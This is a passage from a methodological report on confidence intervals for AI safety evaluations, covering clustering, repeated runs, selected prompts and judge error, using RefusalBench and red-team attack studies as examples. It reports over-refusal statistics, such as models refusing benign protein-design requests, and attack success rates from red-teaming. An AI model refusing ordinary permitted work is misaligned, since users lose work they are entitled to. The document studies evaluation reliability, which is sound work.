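The population formula assumes that the scenarios are drawn at random from a larger population. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. More than half chose at least some items deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, but safety suites are unlikely to use random sampling more often, since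 testers usually write scenarios about the dangers they have thought of. Larsen used the first 876 distinct harmful prompts in an existing data set. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website, and they call it an idealisation to treat their results as estimates for a wider population.

Sometimes the scenarios come from a known, finite list. Weidener and colleagues chose the 15 records behind their positive control from 43 eligible ones. If we treat that choice as random and assume that runs of a prompt always agree, the 15 clean results are compatible with failures on up to seven of the 43 records, or 16%. This is lower than the 21.8% limit because the sample includes a third of the list. However, few people want to know the failure rate on these 43 records, and nobody has a list of the harmful requests that users will send in the future.

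Both kinds of interval also apply only to the test conditions used. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user's request) on 36 prompts from their main benchmark. Refusal rates varied by up to 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. For agents, results also depend on the software that gives the model its tools. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the benchmarks tested so few of these software setups.

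If the scenarios aren't a random sample, the population interval can often still be read as a lower bound on the uncertainty. But it can also miss the failure rate in use. Suppose 5% of the scenarios in a suite like the constructed one are weak spots where the model fails half the time, and it fails 0.5% of the time elsewhere. If users almost never encounter the weak spots, the failure rate in use is about 0.5%. If weak spots make up 30% of use, it is about 15%. The adjusted interval of 0.6% to 13.2% misses both rates, and adding scenarios chosen in the same way would narrow it around the wrong value. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still systematically leave out part of what it should measure.

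The reply fails, however, when testers deliberately cover the whole range. Suppose requests fall into 20 equally common kinds, and the model fails 60% of the time on one kind and 0.5% of the time on each of the others. A suite with ten random prompts of each kind always includes the weak one, so the observed rate has a standard error of only 0.9 points. The clustered standard error would be about 3 points because it allows for suites that miss the weak kind, so the population interval overstates the uncertainty here.

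When an evaluation finds no failures, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. This width is uninformative as a lower bound on uncertainty, because uncertainty can't be negative.

Even where the reply holds, a lower bound on uncertainty can undermine a safety claim but can't establish one. With an upper limit of 13.2%, the constructed suite doesn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%. If the upper limit had been 8%, the developer would still have needed evidence that the suite's scenarios resemble those that will arise in use.

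## Which results in an evaluation suite are independent

Every interval so far has treated some set of units as independent draws. The constructed suite was designed so that these units were the 20 scenarios. In a real suite, results can also share a template, language, content filter, model version or judge, and clustering by each one gives a different interval. Which clusters to use depends on the claim. If the claim should still hold after someone replaces the prompts, then prompts count as random draws. The same applies to models, languages and software.

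### One odds ratio, several intervals

RefusalBench's main study shows how much the choice can matter. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple poses one protein-design task for three targets: a harmless human protein (the benign tier), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated agent (dual-use). They sent every prompt to 19 models five times. Using 12,684 responses from 18 of the models, they fitted a logistic regression to test whether Anthropic's models refuse more than the others, after allowing for task type and tier. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models (odds ratio 21.03).

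The table gives their two intervals and two that we calculated from them.

| Units treated as independent | Standard error of the log odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 141 prompts | 0.19 | 14.58 to 30.34 |
| 18 models | 0.67 | 5.70 to 77.55 |
| Prompts and models together | at most 0.69 | about 5.4 to 82 |
| 18 models, t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.67 | about 2.5 to 175 |

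Clustering by prompt is appropriate for testing whether these 18 models would show the gap on new prompts. A claim about a provider implies that the company's other models would show the gap too, so clustering by model is appropriate for that claim. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval the honest answer.

A variant of the design effect explains the difference. For a regression coefficient, the variance grows by roughly

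1 + (B − 1) × (ICC of the outcome) × (ICC of the predictor)

where B is the cluster size. Every prompt went to all 18 models, so the provider varies within each prompt, and a prompt's general difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Clustering by prompt still matters because the gap between providers varies from prompt to prompt. But a model has only one provider. Within a model's roughly 700 responses the predictor never changes, its ICC is 1, and more responses from that model soon stop helping.

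Even the model-clustered interval is probably too narrow. Only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small when one side of a comparison has so few clusters. The last row of the table roughly adjusts for this. The four models are also closely related. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in only six of 703 matched runs, so together they provide little more information than one model.

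A claim about how unusual Anthropic is among AI companies should count each company as one unit. The 18 models come from 12 companies, and Anthropic's average refusal rate of 79% is the second highest, after 94.6% for Moonshot's single model. If we shuffled the company names at random, Anthropic would rank first or second one time in six. The study gives good evidence that Anthropic's models refuse more often than most rivals' models on this benchmark, but little evidence that Anthropic stands out more than some company would by chance.

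### Reading an ICC of 0.022

Weidener and colleagues report an ICC of only 0.022 for prompts, but even this small correlation matters because the regression has about 90 responses per prompt. For an overall refusal rate, the design effect would be 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3, so an interval that ignored the grouping by prompt would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

They also report a variance of 0.405 between prompts on the log-odds scale. By the latent formula, this gives an ICC of 0.405/(0.405 + 3.29), or 0.11, which is five times the reported 0.022. Both can be right because one describes log-odds and the other describes actual results. Many of the models refuse almost nothing, and a few refuse almost everything, so a harder prompt barely changes their results even if it shifts their log-odds. A rough conversion using the models' overall refusal rates turns the variance of 0.405 into an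 ICC of about 0.015 between actual results, close to the reported figure. An analyst who put 0.11 into the design-effect formula would get nearly 11 instead of 3, so a report should always name the ICC's scale.

An ICC also depends on which other differences the analysis accounts for. When Weidener and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model with random intercepts for models and prompts, the prompt variance rose to 0.85, with a model variance of 2.70. For a single model, a prompt variance of 0.85 implies a latent ICC of about 0.2. Someone planning to test one model should use a figure of that kind, converted to the scale of actual results, rather than one pooled over 18 very different models.

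### Matched prompts treated as separate

To measure how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones, Weidener and colleagues subtract its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. They compute the confidence interval for this difference by adding the two variances, reasoning that the tiers come from disjoint sets of triples. But each triple contains a prompt from both tiers. If a task that attracts refusals in one tier also attracts them in the other, the two rates are positively correlated, and adding their variances makes the interval too wide.

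Treating repeated runs of a prompt as independent has the opposite effect, making the interval too narrow. GPT-5.5 refused 87.7% of dual-use requests and 57.9% of benign ones, a difference of 29.8 points. If all 235 responses per tier are independent, the 95% margin of error is 7.6 points. If the five runs of each prompt always agree, the margin is 17 points. If the model also refuses the dual-use request in every triple where it refuses the benign one, the margin is 13 points. Testers can avoid both errors by computing the difference in refusal rates within each triple and calculating the interval from those 47 differences.

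### Shared templates and paraphrases

Rewording a request adds less information than writing an independent one. In the housing-scam test by Xu and colleagues, each of the 20 scenario families has three legitimate conversations that differ only in tone. GPT-4o raised false alarms in 12 of the 60 conversations (20.0%). A Wilson interval that treats the conversations as independent would run from 11.8% to 31.8%, but the paper's bootstrap over families gives 5.0% to 40.0%. The bootstrap would give exactly this interval if all 12 alarms came from four families, with three alarms each, and the second and third wordings would then have added no information.

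Near-duplicates weaken claims about zero failures in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful responses to 520 prompts (the size of the public benchmark AdvBench) would put the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, assuming the trials are approximately independent. But AdvBench contains near-duplicates, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a 50-prompt subset that earlier researchers had chosen to remove them and exact duplicates. If the 520 prompts provided only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, the bound would be 5.8%.

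Counting repeated responses as independent is especially misleading in small subgroups. In the benign tier, RefusalBench reports that Anthropic's models refused all 60 requests to make a protein more stable, with a Wilson interval of 94.0% to 100%. Those 60 responses come from three prompts, each run five times on four models. For a claim about other prompts of this type, the sample size is three, which gives a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% if the prompts are independent.

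### Crossed factors

When scenarios contain prompts and prompts contain runs, clustering by scenario accounts for the dependence among prompts and runs within each scenario. This is not enough when factors are crossed, as in the earlier example of a suite that tests every scenario in seven languages. Results in the same language share a cause even when their scenarios differ, and clustering by scenario ignores this dependence.

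The missing part of the variance doesn't shrink as testers add scenarios. Suppose failure rates differ between languages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Averaging over seven languages leaves a standard error of 2/√7, or about 0.8 points, even with unlimited scenarios. Two-way clustering includes both parts by adding the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by language, then subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which the sum counts twice. We used the same method for the third row of the odds-ratio table, but left out the subtraction because the study does not report that term.

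Whether the interval should include variation between languages again depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, treats the models that do the rating as a random factor if the conclusion concerns capable models in general, and as a fixed factor if it concerns a specific set. Similarly, a developer who supports exactly seven languages can treat them as fixed, and then only the scenarios and runs contribute to the interval.

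A mixed model with random intercepts for the crossed factors may also need random slopes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding them where the effect of a condition may vary between prompts or sessions. Without them, the interval for a comparison between conditions is too narrow.

### Filters and stock refusals

Of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models in RefusalBench, 2,218 have the same reason code, a general appeal to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think that a small set of standard refusals, perhaps from a filter outside the model, accounts for them. One might conclude that the refusals have an effective sample size of 1.

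That conclusion holds only for some claims. If the claim concerns the service as available to customers in May 2026, the filter is part of what the researchers tested. Results from independently drawn prompts remain independent, just as flips of a single coin do, and the filter doesn't widen the interval. It does make results from prompts with the same trigger more alike, which raises the ICC within templates.

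If the claim is about the underlying model when used without the filter, the filter's refusals are almost no evidence for it, however many there are. If the claim is about later versions of the service, one change to the filter could alter every result at once. The whole suite is then one cluster, and measuring the effect of such changes would require data from several versions.

### Repeated runs that always agree

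Treating repeated runs of one prompt as independent can overstate the evidence. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 112 runs changed from compliance to refusal and one changed the other way, which gives a test statistic of 107. By majority vote over the five runs, 23 prompts changed to refusal and none changed back, so nearly all of the 112 changes come from the same 23 prompts. With prompts as the units, the statistic is 21. Both tests show a real change, but the evidence is much weaker when prompts are the units.

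The same problem makes p-values far too small. In the borderline tier, Anthropic's models refused 35.0% of requests to write analysis scripts and 100% of requests in the other seven task types. Weidener and colleagues report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁵ for this difference, but the data come from only five scripting prompts and 42 others. An exact test that compares prompts cannot give a one-sided p-value below one in 1.5 million, even if all five scripting prompts have lower refusal rates than every other prompt.

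If all five runs of each prompt give the same result, treating the runs as independent makes the confidence interval for the failure rate too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Testers can detect this by counting the prompts whose runs gave mixed results.

### Prompts kept because they worked before

Testers often keep the prompts that broke an earlier model, which makes a suite harder but biases the failure rate. Suppose 10% of candidate prompts make a model fail half the time and the rest make it fail 1% of the time. The average failure rate is 5.9%, so if the testers run each of 1,000 candidates once and keep the failures, they keep about 59. On a second run, the observed failure rate on those prompts drops from 100% to about 43%, although the model has not changed.

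No confidence interval corrects for this selection. The 43% describes the kept prompts well but is seven times the rate among the candidates. Comparing the new model with the old one is also unfair if the old model's score comes from the run that selected the prompts. The testers should rerun the old model on the kept prompts and use that result for the comparison. They should also record which prompts are variations on one successful idea, because those prompts form a cluster.

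Choosing among attack settings has a similar effect, as does counting the best of many attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a success rate for a few selected settings doesn't show whether those settings are typical. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, so a best-of-many success rate can't be compared with a failure rate per response.

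Burnat and Davidson's plan for a larger version of their study involves a milder form of selection. They would sort prompts into easy, medium and hard by how often one reference model refuses them. Some of that sorting would reflect chance and quirks of the reference model, so a different model would show smaller gaps between the groups. They intend to repeat the sorting with other reference models as a check.

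### Unequal clusters and too few of them

The usual design-effect formula assumes clusters of similar size. When sizes differ a lot, using the plain average size makes the design effect too small, because most results come from the large clusters. B should instead be the size-weighted average, Σn²/Σn. Suppose one scenario has 105 prompts and 19 others have five each. The plain average is ten, but the weighted average is 57.5. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 6.7 instead of 1.9, and the 200 results are equivalent to about 30 independent ones rather than 105. Testers could also average the scenarios' failure rates with equal weights, but that estimates a different quantity.

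Clustering at a higher level leaves fewer units for estimating the variance. The 95% multiplier from the t distribution is 2.09 with 20 clusters, 2.36 with eight, 3.18 with four and 12.7 with two. A standard error estimated from two or three clusters can also be far too small by chance, so clustering at the highest level is not always the safe choice.

Results also differ more between methods when there are few clusters. Burnat and Davidson's pilot, which had 20 items, tested whether later training changed the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance. The p-value was 0.025 with clustered standard errors but 0.18 with the cluster bootstrap. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction for prompts that share a scenario, citing simulations in which they were more accurate than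 bootstrapping. Neither method is reliable enough to use alone when failures are rare.

### Agent benchmarks with few scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues studied a suite with many results at one level and very few at another. They analysed 29,923 attempts by AI agents at tasks from nine benchmarks. Each agent combined one of 54 models with one of 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Each benchmark has between 33 and 307 tasks but only two or three scaffolds.

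For each benchmark, they estimated how reliably it ranks the underlying models:

reliability = σ²(model) / [ σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/T + σ²(model × scaffold)/S + σ²(rest)/(TS) ]

T is the number of tasks and S is the number of scaffolds. The term σ²(model × scaffold) measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains T but does not change σ²(model × scaffold)/S.

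This is why even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. That limit implies that the scaffold-dependent variance is about 11 times the variance between models, so reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 11 scaffolds even with unlimited tasks. This estimate is rough because two scaffolds are too few to estimate that variance well. A related measure, of how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking, has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577 on this benchmark.

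If the claim is instead about complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, reliability is 0.935 or higher on every benchmark. A company that sells one agent can treat its scaffold as fixed and gain precision by adding tasks, but estimating the underlying model's safety requires testing it with more scaffolds.

These benchmarks test capability, and the reliabilities are for rankings, so the numbers don't carry over to failure rates on safety suites, although the structure does. The problem may be worse for absolute failure rates, because a scaffold that raises every model's failure rate equally changes every rate but not the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks.

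Spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. For a ranking across different kinds of agent task, using all nine benchmarks is projected to raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 with the same total number of tasks.

### Errors by the judge

All results in a suite usually share one grader, or judge, whose mistakes don't average out as the suite grows. If π is the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the judge flags and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, the expected observed rate is

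q = πs + (1 − π)f

If the true failure rate is 0.1% and a judge catches 90% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the observed rate is 0.0009 + 0.0050, or 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. In 10,000 responses, the judge flags about 59, of which 50 are false alarms. The Wilson interval is 0.46% to 0.76%, which excludes the true rate. A larger suite would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

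Solving the formula for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening in 1978:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form for failure rates. The difficulty near zero is that f has to be known very precisely. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. In our notation, the variance behind it is

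Var(π) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where people have checked the judge on m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ failures. Suppose they checked 400 acceptable responses and found two false alarms. The second term is then about 21 times the first, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge. The corrected estimate is 0.1% with a margin of about 0.8 points. Reducing the margin from false positives to 0.05 points would take about 95,000 checked responses.

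When failures are rare, reviewing every flagged response by hand takes little work (59 reviews in this example) and removes all the false positives. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of unflagged responses to find out what the judge missed. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the failure rate among unflagged responses.

Missed failures matter most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, found that its judge caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. It concludes that an observed rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If such labels show that the judge catches at least 20% of failures, an upper limit of 0.1% on the observed rate becomes 0.5% on the true rate. But if the judge misses one kind of failure entirely, the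 results set no upper limit on the rate of that kind.

Lee and colleagues' formula assumes independent test items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include clusters. Its analysis draws 82 scientific papers with replacement, keeps all comparisons from each, draws new values for the judge's two accuracy rates and applies the correction. It repeats these steps 10,000 times. This works for the rates in that study, but if the judge had made no false alarms in the human-checked sample, every redrawn false-positive rate would be zero, which is how the bootstrap usually fails near 0% or 100%.

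Both methods also assume that the judge is equally accurate on all responses, which is often false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges performed only slightly better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks, and that some attacks seem successful mainly because they trigger false positives. Nguyen and colleagues graded one group of attacks in two ways and got a success rate of 96.0% from a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% from a language-model judge. The disagreement alone doesn't show which grader was wrong, but many of the responses they inspected only translated the request, which suggests that the phrase search counted too many successes.

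Using the same judge for two models can also bias the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Applying a correction estimated from one model's answers to both models can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true difference.

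RefusalBench includes a side experiment with different system prompts, in which one of three judge models labelled 58.1% of the responses it saw as non-responsive, although many were long technical answers. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1 had a refusal rate of 93.3% when that label was counted as a refusal and 15.0% (Wilson interval 10.5% to 20.9%) when it was left out. Weidener and colleagues found the fault by reading the responses, since calculating clusters would not have revealed it.

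### Checks to run before reporting an interval

The most useful check is to compute the interval at every plausible cluster level. The table does this for the rate at which Anthropic's four models refused benign requests in RefusalBench, which was 43.8% of 938 responses. The figures are approximate because they come from published averages.

| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | Standard error | 95% margin |
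|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 938 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| Prompt | 47 | at most 7 points | at most 15 points |
| Task type | 8 | about 9 points | about 22 points |
| Model | 4 | about 11 points | about 35 points |

The margins at the different levels differ by a factor of about ten, so the choice of level should depend on the claim being made. If the claim is only about these four models and these eight task types, prompts are the right units, and the margin is smaller than the table's 15 points because differences between task types no longer count as sampling error. If the claim extends to other types of protein-design tasks, the margin is about 22 points. Four closely related models support almost no precise claim about Anthropic's models in general.

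Leaving out one unit at a time, such as a model or a task type, shows how much each one affects a rate. Without Opus 4.7, the refusal rate drops from 43.8% to 32.8%. Without the enzyme-design prompts, it falls by about 8 points, and leaving out any other task type changes it by at most about 4. For a suite with few failures, testers should do this for scenarios first, then for templates, languages and sources of prompts. If leaving out one scenario removes most of the failures, the report should name that scenario next to the overall rate.

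Testers can check for some kinds of dependence without statistics by searching for near-identical prompts, counting distinct refusal texts, and looking for a phrase or trick common to the failures. They can also send a few prompts by a route without the content filter, if one exists, and grade a sample with a second judge to see whether the result depends on the first. Burnat and Davidson regraded all 5,040 of their responses with a second judge. Under the original judge, three of four differences between models in the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance were significant, but only one remained significant under the second.
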